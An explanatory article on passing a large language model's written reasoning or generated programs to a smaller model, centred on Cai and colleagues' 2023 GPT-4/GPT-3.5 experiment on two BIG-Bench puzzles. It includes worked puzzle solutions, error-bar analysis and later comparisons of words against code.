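# Whether a large model's written reasoning helps a smaller model, and how it compares with human-written reasoning and with tools

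## Written reasoning, the ways to pass it on, and the two puzzles

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The *prompt* is the text a user gives the model to continue. When a question takes several steps to solve, the model can answer straight away or first write out the steps that lead to the answer. Those written steps are a *chain of thought*. A *trace* is one chain of thought, written by a model or a person, for one problem.

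A trace is ordinary text, so anyone can copy it from one model and paste it in front of another. Since 2022 researchers have tried this in several ways, usually in the hope that a small, cheap model will do better with the reasoning of a large, expensive one. Some of these experiments worked and some did not. In a test on two logic puzzles, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, found that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4 helped the weaker GPT-3.5 no more than human-written reasoning did, while a program that GPT-4 had written helped it a great deal. The model that writes the reasoning is the *source model*, and the model that gets it, usually the weaker one, is the *receiving model*. (Papers also write teacher and student, provider and receiver, or tool maker and tool user.)

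### Chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers had trained models on written-out solutions before 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed that a large enough model can write out its reasoning without extra training, given a few examples in the prompt.

*Zero-shot* prompting includes no solved examples, and *few-shot* prompting includes a few. Each solved example, called a *demonstration*, is a different problem of the same kind with its answer. One of Wei and colleagues' examples is about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11. Their version first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to answer a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary demonstration, it answered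 27. After the one with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Eight demonstrations of this kind raised the score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The largest PaLM has 540 billion parameters. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

The content of the steps matters, and they have to come before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on another Google model, LaMDA, which solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems without steps and 14.3% with them. It solved 6.4% when the demonstrations had a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. A model writes in order, so each step can build on the results already written.

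A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that the demonstrations were optional. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the accuracy of a large version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. A second prompt then asked for the final answer in a fixed form. With this method, a source model can generate reasoning traces for any number of problems without anyone writing the first one by hand.

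### Why anyone wanted to pass it down

Adding written steps to the demonstrations improved accuracy only in large models. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 4.9% with ordinary demonstrations and 4.1% with steps, and a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. According to Wei and colleagues, the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. Below that size, the models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another.

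The small models could not reliably do even a toy task with almost nothing to work out. The task is to take the last letter of each word in a name and join them, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". The demonstrations already show the whole pattern, and the model only has to repeat it with other letters.

Wei and colleagues noted that their method is costly to run because it needs such large models, and suggested research on bringing out reasoning in smaller ones. Two papers took this up later in 2022. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues asked whether training could transfer reasoning ability to models under 10 billion parameters, since chain-of-thought prompting lowers the accuracy of models that small. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun cited the expense of running models with hundreds of billions of parameters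 as their motive.

The size threshold no longer holds. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested receiving models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all of them *reasoning models*, which are trained to write a long trace before they answer. One with 1.7 billion parameters solved 46% of a set of problems from AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, using only its own trace. In 2022, a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters solved 0.5% of a set of grade-school problems with chain-of-thought prompting. For small models today, the question is usually whether a stronger model's text adds anything to the reasoning they would write anyway.

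### Four routes from one model to another

The easiest way to pass on written reasoning is to use the source model's traces as demonstrations. The source model solves a handful of problems once, and its solutions go into the prompt before every new question. These examples give no information about the new answer, so the receiving model has to pick up the method from them and carry out every step itself. If it is weak at carrying out steps, the examples may not help much.

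Alternatively, the source model can work on the same question that the receiving model must answer. The receiving model then gets the question along with this *same-problem trace*, and how much work remains depends on how much of the trace it gets. A complete trace normally contains the final answer, which the receiving model can copy. This *answer leakage* makes a high score hard to interpret. To get around it, Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten pieces and gave the receiving model the first piece, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the receiving model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue reasoning from where the trace broke off. Using same-problem traces is the only method that needs the source model for every question, so it saves money only if the source model can stop early.

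*Fine-tuning on traces*, also called distillation, changes the receiving model itself. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of texts. Ho and colleagues had a large GPT-3 model write a trace for each training problem, using Kojima and colleagues' sentence as the prompt. They discarded the traces that ended in a wrong answer, then trained a much smaller model to produce the remaining traces when given the questions. After this training, when the smaller model is given a new problem, it has no help in its prompt and has to write its own trace.

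The last route replaces the words with a *tool*, a program that a computer runs to get the answer. In Cai and colleagues' version, GPT-4 sees three solved examples and writes one Python function for the whole class of problems. The receiving model only has to translate each question into the function's inputs. The program then carries out the method, so any error after the translation comes from the program.

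Each way of passing on reasoning leaves the small model very different work to do, so whether the reasoning transfers can have four different answers for the same two models, and no one answer predicts the others. Suppose a small model understands word problems but often adds wrongly. With demonstrations, it will still add wrongly, because it has to do the additions in the new problem itself. With a complete trace for the same problem, it will look excellent, because it can copy the total. With a program, it will also do well, because it only has to pick the right numbers out of the text. After fine-tuning, it may or may not do well, depending on whether the training improved its adding or only taught it the layout of a good solution.

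The effect of written reasoning can also vary by task, even when it is passed on in the same way. When Cheng and colleagues made the receiving models answer immediately, the models solved AIME problems almost entirely from traces that already stated the answer. On a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, they were often right before the answer appeared in the trace, apparently from information learned earlier.

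### Five books on a shelf

Cai and colleagues' two puzzles come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, and each has a version with five objects. Their appendix includes an example of each puzzle that is short enough to solve by hand.

In *Logical Deduction (5)* the solver works out the order of five objects from clues. The example has a white, a green, a brown, a gray and an orange book on a shelf. There are four clues:

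- The gray book is to the right of the orange book.
- The green book is second from the right.
- The brown book is to the right of the white book.
- The brown book is to the left of the orange book.

The question is which book stands third from the left.

Green is second from the right in a row of five, so it goes in the fourth place. According to the other clues, white is left of brown, brown is left of orange, and orange is left of gray, so those four books fill the remaining places in that order. The order is white, brown, orange, green, gray, and the third book from the left is orange.

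Solving this puzzle is a search. Five books can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each clue rules some of them out. The first leaves 60, placing the green book leaves 12, the white and brown clue leaves 6, and the last clue leaves one. A person starts with a clue that fixes a book's position instead of listing all 120 orders, and most of the skill lies in choosing that clue. Solvers can also recover from some mistakes, because they can check a finished order against the four clues and see at once whether one fails.

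### Five players on a soccer team

In *Tracking Shuffled Objects (5)* the solver follows five objects or roles through a series of swaps. In the example, five players start a soccer match in five positions, then trade positions in pairs, five times. The question is where Eve ends up. The whole solution is a table with five entries, brought up to date after each swap:

| | Alice | Bob | Claire | Dave | Eve |
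|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | goalkeeper | left midfielder | right winger | striker | center midfielder |
| Alice and Claire swap | right winger | left midfielder | goalkeeper | striker | center midfielder |
| Alice and Bob swap | left midfielder | right winger | goalkeeper | striker | center midfielder |
| Dave and Bob swap | left midfielder | striker | goalkeeper | right winger | center midfielder |
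| Bob and Eve swap | left midfielder | center midfielder | goalkeeper | right winger | striker |
| Dave and Eve swap | left midfielder | center midfielder | goalkeeper | striker | right winger |

Eve finishes as right winger.

This puzzle requires no search or choices. A demonstration can convey the rule in one line, and the difficulty is in applying it five times in a row without a mistake. Suppose that at the third swap the solver gives Dave the position Bob had at the start, left midfielder, instead of the one Bob holds by then. Eve then wrongly ends up as left midfielder even if every later step is correct. A mistake in Claire's entry alone wouldn't change Eve's answer, because Claire takes no part after the first swap. But most entries affect later ones, and the solver has no list of clues to check the final table against, so the only way to check it is to do the swaps again.

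Models make this kind of error too. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to sort the digits 3 1 4 2 5 by swapping neighbors. The first swap is correct. The second should give 1 4 3 2 5, but the model writes 1 4 2 3 5, and at the third step it makes a correct swap on the wrong row.

The way a trace writes out the puzzle's state seems to matter a good deal for small models. In early trials for *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), every small model got almost no steps right on a swap puzzle with five unlabeled boxes. The final puzzle used four numbered boxes, and each step repeated its swap and wrote out the full arrangement, so that the test would measure how well models track the arrangement and not how well they follow a format.

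Swap puzzles interest theorists because, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other tracking task in the same family (called NC¹ in complexity theory) can be recast as a task of this type with five or more objects. The puzzles are also easy to lengthen. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests models as recent as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on puzzles in which five people trade rooms up to 1,000 times, and an answer counts only if all five rooms are right.

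The BIG-Bench versions are more lenient because each of the two five-object puzzles offers five options. Guessing scores 20%, so a receiving model's 37% is better than it may look. Guessing scores higher when there are fewer objects. Kojima and colleagues used the three-object version of the swap puzzle, where guessing scores 33%. Their large GPT-3 model got 31.3% when it answered directly, no better than chance, and 52.4% when it wrote out its steps.

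## GPT-4's reasoning given to GPT-3.5, 2023

The experiment takes up one paragraph and one small table near the end of a paper that is mainly about programs. A call to GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much as a call to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so anything GPT-4 could write once and hand down would save money, and reasoning in plain words is simpler to produce than a tested program. Cai and colleagues tried handing it down on the two five-object puzzles, and the heading of the paragraph gives their verdict: "CoT as a tool does not help". (CoT is short for chain of thought.)

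Cai and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with "Let's think step by step", the sentence popularized by Kojima and colleagues, and gave it no demonstrations. They then passed the steps GPT-4 wrote to GPT-3.5 Turbo and had it answer the test questions, 240 for each puzzle according to their description of the setup. For comparison, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores with human-written reasoning from their main results. They describe that reasoning only as few-shot chain-of-thought demonstrations provided by Suzgun and colleagues (2022). The first version of their paper, posted in May 2023, has the same paragraph on this experiment and the same numbers.

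| | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's reasoning | GPT-3.5 Turbo with human-written demonstrations | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's program | GPT-4 with human-written demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction (5) | 36.8% | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 63.2% | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% |

The last column, from the paper's main results, shows that GPT-4 could do both puzzles, so the low score of 36.8% doesn't come from GPT-4 being unable to order five books.

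That column makes GPT-4 look a little better than it should, because it scored 88.8% and 100% with human-written demonstrations in its prompt but wrote the traces without them. In *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 got 66.8% and 25.2% on the same two puzzles with no demonstrations and no request for steps. In *Orca 2* (2023), also without demonstrations, it got 67.6% and 60.0%. Mukherjee and colleagues add that GPT-4 has a known contamination problem with BIG-Bench, meaning that some of the test material was in its training data.

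### How large the gaps are

The standard error is the usual measure of how much a score on 240 questions would vary on another 240 questions of the same kind. For questions marked only right or wrong, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. For the 36.8% score, this is √(0.368 × 0.632 / 240) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. The other three scores for written reasoning with GPT-3.5 Turbo have standard errors of 3.0 or 3.1 points. Smaller tests have larger standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a model that gets half of 164 questions right.

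The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 4.4 points for both puzzles.

On Logical Deduction (5), the human-written demonstrations score 29.6 points higher than GPT-4's reasoning. The gap is 6.8 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 38 points, so it is too large to come from chance in the choice of questions. On Tracking Shuffled Objects (5), GPT-4's reasoning scores 1.6 points higher, about a third of a standard error. The interval runs from 7 points worse than the human-written text to 10 points better, so the result is a tie, though either could be ahead by several points.

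In their table caption, Cai and colleagues call performance with GPT-4's reasoning "similar" to performance with human-written reasoning. That is true only of the swap puzzle, because on the ordering puzzle GPT-3.5 Turbo lost almost half of its correct answers. In the main text they write "similar or even worse", which fits the results better.

When two runs use the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. This reduces the noise, because a question that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with another. The method requires the result for every question, but Cai and colleagues printed only the totals.

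It is still possible to check whether that method could support the 1.6-point lead, because the four scores indicate how many questions were used. None of them fits 240 questions. For example, 36.8% of 240 is 88.3, and neither 88 nor 89 correct answers rounds to 36.8%. All four fit 250 questions exactly, as 92, 166, 158 and 154 correct answers. Each puzzle's full set in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder BIG-Bench tasks, has 250 questions, according to *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2024). So Cai and colleagues probably ran the written-reasoning tests on the full sets. Using 250 questions instead of 240 barely changes the standard errors.

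The lead on the swap puzzle is then four questions, 158 against 154. Even if the two runs agreed on all the other 246 questions, which is the best case for the lead being real, all four disagreements would favor the same run one time in eight by luck alone.

The standard error accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation in the prompt text, which may matter more. GPT-4 would have written somewhat different traces if it had been run again. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by Wei and colleagues that accuracy on one symbolic task changed by up to 28.2% depending on which human annotator wrote the demonstrations. That is nearly the size of the gap on Logical Deduction (5). So the gap is real for the particular texts that Cai and colleagues used, but comparing one batch of GPT-4's traces with one set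 of human demonstrations gives only weak evidence about GPT-4 and human writers in general.

### Compared with no help at all

"Does not help" here means that GPT-4's reasoning did not beat human-written reasoning. Cai and colleagues did not report how GPT-3.5 Turbo does on these puzzles when given only the question, but Mukherjee and colleagues did. It answered 38.8% correctly on Logical Deduction (5) and 18.4%, no better than guessing, on Tracking Shuffled Objects (5).

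Compared with those scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's reasoning in its prompt rose from guessing to 63.2% on the swaps but stayed about the same on the ordering puzzle, at 36.8%. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differed and, as Mukherjee and colleagues warn, OpenAI updated its models often. A two-point difference between the papers is too small to interpret, but an update is unlikely to explain a 45-point difference.

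Even the 45 points may have little to do with GPT-4. Mukherjee and colleagues had the models answer directly, and a model that writes out the swaps one at a time will do better, whoever showed it how. The GPT-3 model that Kojima and colleagues tested on the three-object version improved this way without any demonstrations. Without a run of GPT-3.5 Turbo prompted only with "Let's think step by step", nobody can tell how much of the 63.2% to credit to GPT-4's text.

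The near-tie on the swaps plausibly came from GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes in carrying out the method. GPT-4 scored 100% with the human-written demonstrations, so they did convey the method, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 61.6%. If every puzzle has five swaps, like the soccer example, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a score of 62% corresponds to about 91% accuracy per swap (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). A better-written demonstration does little to prevent such mistakes, which would explain why the two texts led to scores within two points of each other and why the score rose to 99.6% when a program did the swapping.

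### Details missing from the paper

Cai and colleagues write that an appendix contains all the prompts they used. It has prompts for making, testing and packaging a program, and for choosing among programs, but none for this experiment. They also don't report how many traces they gave GPT-3.5, whether those traces reached the right answers, or their length or format, and they print no example.

The number of traces matters because the comparison may be uneven. Three would be a natural guess, since GPT-4 worked from three solved examples when it wrote a program. If GPT-3.5 Turbo saw one trace from GPT-4 and several human-written demonstrations, part of the 29.6 points could come from the difference in the amount of text.

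It matters more whether anyone checked the traces. Each program GPT-4 wrote had to pass tests on three further puzzles, and GPT-4 could retry when a test failed. Cai and colleagues mention no such check for the reasoning, though it would have been easy because BIG-Bench includes the answers.

The paper doesn't state outright that the traces served as demonstrations. It describes "reusing" the reasoning in a pipeline "similar to" the one for programs, which suggests that GPT-4 solved a few puzzles once and that the same text was placed before every test question. GPT-4 could instead have written a trace for each test question, but the score on the ordering puzzle is evidence against this. If GPT-3.5 Turbo could have copied the answer from the trace, it should have scored about as well as GPT-4 does without demonstrations, which is around two thirds, but it scored 36.8%.

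### Why the ordering puzzle and not the swaps

One possible explanation is that some of GPT-4's traces were wrong. If GPT-4 solves two thirds of the ordering puzzles without demonstrations, three traces will all be right only about 30% of the time. Asking GPT-4 for steps should raise that percentage by an unknown amount.

Researchers disagree about how much a wrong trace hurts. Zhang and colleagues had a GPT-3 model write its own demonstrations for arithmetic problems, using the same "Let's think step by step" prompt. Without demonstrations, the model had got 128 of 600 problems wrong. It still failed on 25.8% of those 128 when given demonstrations from randomly chosen problems, and on 46.9% when given demonstrations from the most similar problems, because those traces often contained the same mistake. For example, when asked how long a chef needs to cook the rest of the potatoes, the model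 worked out the time for all of them, as the sample traces had done. Ordering puzzles from BIG-Bench are all of one type, so any wrong trace there would be for a very similar problem. Zhang and colleagues also found that one or two bad demonstrations out of eight did no harm, but one bad trace out of three is a larger share.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that wrong steps in demonstrations lowered a model's accuracy surprisingly little. They rewrote the steps in a set of human-written demonstrations so that they made no sense. In a problem about 32 and 42 chocolates of which the owners eat 35, the new steps subtract 32 from 42 and later introduce an unexplained 6. A GPT-3 model solved 48.5% of a sample of grade-school problems with the proper steps, 39.5% with the nonsensical ones and 15.4% with no steps. It solved 23.1% with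 the steps in scrambled order and 11.0% with steps unrelated to the question. But the nonsensical chocolate steps still end in the right answer, 39, whereas a trace in which GPT-4 got the puzzle wrong would end in a wrong one, so this result is only partly reassuring.

The swap puzzle is also evidence that wrong traces are not the whole explanation. Without demonstrations, GPT-4 did no better on the swaps than on the ordering puzzle in either of the Orca papers, so its traces for the swaps were at least as likely to be wrong, yet they did no visible harm. However, asking for steps may help much more on the swaps, because the model can then write out the five updates, and that would weaken this argument.

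GPT-4 may also have skipped steps. For the five books, it could have written that green is fourth, so the order is white, brown, orange, green, gray. This is correct and enough for a strong model, but a weaker model that imitates it has to get from the clues to the full order in one step, roughly as it does when it answers directly. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same with GPT-4's reasoning as with direct answers. Skipping steps is less likely in the swaps puzzle, because the puzzle lists the swaps one by one and the natural way to write the solution is to follow the list.

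Loose formatting could have a similar effect. The puzzles are multiple choice, and a trace that GPT-4 wrote without an example to follow might end with a sentence about the orange book when the grading expects the letter E. If GPT-3.5 Turbo copied that format, some of its right answers could have been marked wrong. GPT-4 probably formatted its answers the same way on both puzzles, though, and the 63.2% score on the swaps suggests that formatting did little harm there.

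The last possible explanation is that a search is hard to show in prose. A finished solution to an ordering puzzle shows which clue the writer picked but not why, and the next puzzle needs a different clue. This would explain the difference between the puzzles, but it is also incomplete, because GPT-3.5 Turbo got 66.4% with human-written demonstrations, which are prose too. Those demonstrations conveyed enough of the method to help, and GPT-4's evidently conveyed less.

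The four scores, together with the baselines from elsewhere, show that GPT-4 could do the puzzles, that GPT-3.5 Turbo can use some of what GPT-4 writes, and that words can help teach the ordering puzzle. Wrong traces, skipped steps or a format problem peculiar to the ordering puzzle could each still explain the 36.8%. Reading the traces would probably be enough to tell these explanations apart, but Cai and colleagues printed none.

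## Programs in place of written reasoning

On both puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with GPT-4's program than with any written reasoning. Most of the paper by Cai and colleagues is about getting GPT-4 to write such a program without a person writing or checking any code.

### How GPT-4 makes a tool

GPT-4 receives three solved puzzles of one type and an instruction to write a generic Python function for that type, using only the standard libraries. If the function doesn't run, the error message is added to the conversation and GPT-4 tries again, up to three times.

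GPT-4 then gets three more puzzles with their answers and writes a short test for each. The test turns the puzzle's text into inputs for the function, calls the function, matches the result to one of the options and compares that option with the right answer. When a test fails, GPT-4 can rewrite the test but not the function, so the whole attempt fails if the function is flawed. Cai and colleagues saw error messages lead to a successful correction at this stage only twice in 60 attempts.

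The tests also serve as examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which turned out to be their main use. GPT-4 combines the function's code and the three tested calls into a single text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gets that text along with each new puzzle. It has one try per puzzle to write a few lines of Python modeled on the sample calls, which a computer then runs.

So the receiving model still works from demonstrations, but these show how to translate a puzzle into a function call, not how to solve one.

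### The five books as a search

For Logical Deduction (5), GPT-4 wrote a function that takes a list of objects and a list of conditions. It goes through the possible orders one at a time and returns the first order that meets every condition. For the five books, the call lists the colors and restates the four clues, with positions numbered 0 to 4 from the left:

| Clue | Condition in the call |
|---|---|
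| The gray book is to the right of the orange book | gray's position is greater than orange's |
| The green book is second from the right | green's position is the number of books minus 2, which is 3 |
| The brown book is to the right of the white book | brown's position is greater than white's |
| The brown book is to the left of the orange book | brown's position is less than orange's |

The function first checks the order in which the call lists the books: white, green, brown, gray, orange. That order and the next nine fail. The eleventh is white, brown, orange, green, gray, which meets all four conditions, so the function stops without checking the other 109. The last lines of the call find the book at position 2, which is orange, and match it to option E.

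Unlike a person solving the puzzle by hand, the program doesn't need a good clue to start from, and GPT-3.5 Turbo never has to choose one.

### The soccer team as a simulation

The function for Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) keeps a table of who holds what and updates it after each swap. GPT-4 named the function after a square dance, presumably because one of its three examples was about dancers changing partners. The function works equally well for soccer positions, since it uses names and positions only as labels.

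For each pair, the function looks up both people's current positions before writing the two new entries. When Dave and Bob swap, Bob is by then the right winger, so the function gives that position to Dave. This prevents the mistake described earlier, in which a solver gives Dave the position Bob had at the start. After the fifth swap, Eve is the right winger, which is option C.

GPT-3.5 Turbo has even less to do here than with the books. It copies five names with their starting positions, then five pairs of names in the order the puzzle gives them.

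### What the tools achieved

Cai and colleagues also tried the method on four other tasks. The table gives each model's accuracy without and with the tool that GPT-4 made. Without the tool, the prompt had human-written demonstrations with steps for the first four tasks and solved examples without steps for the last two.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo without | GPT-3.5 Turbo with | GPT-4 without | GPT-4 with |
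|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction (5) | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Closing a sequence of brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 87.5% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Finding a meeting time for two people | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |

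The paper gives 240 test questions, but the tool scores on the two puzzles all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 232. On that count, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 185 ordering puzzles right and missed one swap puzzle. Its lead of 13.3 points over human-written demonstrations on the ordering puzzle is a little over three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

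On the ordering puzzle, GPT-4 scored 2.2 points lower with its own tool than without it, but the standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so the two results are effectively equal. The tool is a program that searches every order, so GPT-4's score of 86.6% with it, rather than near 100%, needs explaining.

The savings are large when there are many puzzles of one type. If all calls are equally long, and a GPT-3.5 Turbo call costs 1 unit and a GPT-4 call costs 15, answering 240 puzzles with GPT-4 costs 3,600 units. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo and a tool costs 240 units plus the few GPT-4 calls that made the tool. Ten of those calls would bring the total to 390 units.

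In these tests, the type of each puzzle was already known. In practice, questions come mixed together, so Cai and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the right tool for each of 100 questions drawn from all six tasks. It chose correctly 95% of the time. If the same rate held for the ordering puzzle, the 79.7% would drop to about 76%. In a similar test that included types with no tool yet, it made the right decision 96% of the time.

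### Which models can make a tool, and which can use one

GPT-4 produced a working tool in three of five attempts for the ordering puzzle, four of five for the swaps, and three of five for the meeting task. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all five attempts at each task. On the ordering puzzle and the swaps, its functions usually worked only on the three examples it had seen. Five attempts per task is a small number, but the totals are 10 of 15 for GPT-4 and 0 of 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

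GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded every time on the other three tasks. Sorting words takes one line of Python, and a model that can produce that line doesn't need a stronger model to write it.

GPT-4's failures matter little, because the tests catch most bad functions and only one attempt has to succeed. If two attempts in five fail, three attempts will all fail about 6% of the time.

Using a tool is easier than making one, but it still takes some ability. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4's tools to a range of older and smaller OpenAI models:

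| Model using the tool | Logical Deduction (5) | Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 99.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | 58.2% | 100% |
| davinci | 11.6% | 62.1% |
| curie | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| babbage | 11.6% | 16.4% |
| ada | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The bottom four are versions of GPT-3 in order of size, with ada the smallest. Its scores of 3.0% and 5.2% are far below the 20% expected from picking a letter at random, because code with a faulty call often doesn't run and so gives no answer.

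Every model in the table did better on the swaps than on the ordering puzzle, and davinci did 50 points better. Translating the swaps is close to copying, so davinci did it well enough to get most of those puzzles right. In the ordering puzzle, a clue such as "second from the right" has to become a statement about positions, and davinci rarely translated a whole puzzle correctly.

### Why the remaining errors are translation errors

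Cai and colleagues didn't analyze the failures on the two puzzles, but a wrong answer has to come from the lines that the receiving model wrote, either in the inputs or in the part that matches the result to an option. Every model in the table called the same function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. The ordering function can consider all 120 orders, so if the conditions restate the clues correctly and only one order fits them, it must return that order. The swap function follows the rules exactly.

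A single reversed clue can produce a wrong answer with no sign of a problem in the output. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo writes that gray's position is *less* than orange's. Three orders now fit the conditions, and the function returns the first one it finds: white, brown, gray, green, orange. The third book from the left is gray, which gives the wrong answer, D. A function that checked all 120 orders would have found the other two and exposed the mistake, since the puzzle is supposed to have one solution.

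Some mistranslations don't change the answer. If GPT-3.5 Turbo took "second from the right" to mean the far right, the function would return white, brown, orange, gray, green, and the third book would still be orange.

If a typical puzzle has four clues and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong, a score of 79.7% corresponds to about 94% accuracy per clue, and GPT-4's 86.6% to about 96%. Small error rates per clue add up, much as they did per swap when GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned in words.

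This also suggests why the tool didn't help GPT-4. A solver who works in words can check a finished order against the original clues, but the function checks its order only against the translated conditions, so an order based on a mistranslated clue still passes. The sample calls also contain code with no reasoning before it, so GPT-4 had to translate each puzzle directly. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether it would have done better by first writing out what each clue means.

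On the bracket task, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the tool better than GPT-4, the stronger model, scoring 92.2% against 87.5%. The task is to add the brackets missing from the end of a sequence. The function does this correctly if it gets the sequence unchanged, but the paper reports that GPT-4 sometimes closed some of the brackets itself while copying the sequence into the call, so the function worked on the wrong input.

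### Words against code in 2025

*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 66 tasks, including both five-object puzzles. Each model attempted every task in four ways: in words, in Python, with Z3 and with a constraint solver. Z3 is a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements all true. A constraint solver takes variables, the values each one may have and the conditions they must meet, and searches for a combination that works.

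In this experiment, each model worked without help from a stronger one. It got only the question and a request for a program of the given kind, with no examples, and had to write a new program every time. It could revise a program up to three times. This tests the ability to make a tool as well as use it, which GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked in 2023.

The next table has results for three models. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, GPT-4o is a large 2024 model from OpenAI, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The last two puzzles come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a 2025 successor to BIG-Bench Hard. Its Shuffled Objects task is a new version of the swap puzzle. Its zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues which person has which attributes, are the closest match to the ordering puzzle.

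| Puzzle | Model | Words | Python | Z3 | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction (5) | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 56.0% | 46.8% | 64.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 93.2% | 94.0% | 87.6% | 96.4% |
| | QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8% | 3.6% | 34.8% | 16.8% |
| | GPT-4o | 98.4% | 100% | 82.0% | 36.8% |
| | QwQ-32B | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
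| Zebra puzzles (harder) | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| | GPT-4o | 38.0% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| | QwQ-32B | 44.5% | 15.5% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Shuffled Objects (harder) | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 29.5% | 59.0% | 36.0% | 23.5% |
| | QwQ-32B | 41.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B did better with written reasoning than with code on both of the older puzzles. The 2023 experiment, which seems to show the opposite, measured something different. In that experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo did well with a program that a stronger model had written and tested, and it couldn't have written that program itself. Qwen2.5-7B had to write its own untested program for every question.

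The small model did gain from Python where the program is trivial. On the BIG-Bench Hard version of word sorting, its score rose from 32.4% when it reasoned in words to 97.2% when it used Python, much like GPT-3.5 Turbo's rise from 59.2% to 98.3% with GPT-4's tool. On object counting, it rose from 56.0% to 82.8%. Apparently, a small model can use code without help when a line or two is enough, but needs a stronger model's program when the task requires designing one.

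GPT-4o's results show that the kind of program has to suit the puzzle. Of the methods tested, the constraint solver gave GPT-4o its best score on the ordering puzzle, 96.4%, and by far its worst on the swaps, 36.8%. Ordering the books means searching for an arrangement that meets certain conditions, which is what a constraint solver does. Swapping is a sequence of updates, and to describe it as conditions the model has to introduce new variables for each step of the game. In Python, the swaps need only a short loop, and GPT-4o got all of them right. The differences on the ordering puzzle are smaller and less certain, since the constraint solver's 3.2-point lead over reasoning in words is only about 1.6 standard errors.

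On the harder puzzles, most formats did badly because the programs often didn't run. Only 19% of GPT-4o's Python programs for the zebra puzzles ran without an error, and it solved 6.5% of the puzzles with Python, compared with 38.0% when it reasoned in words. But on the harder swap puzzle, 83.5% of its Python programs ran, and its score doubled from 29.5% in words to 59.0% with Python.

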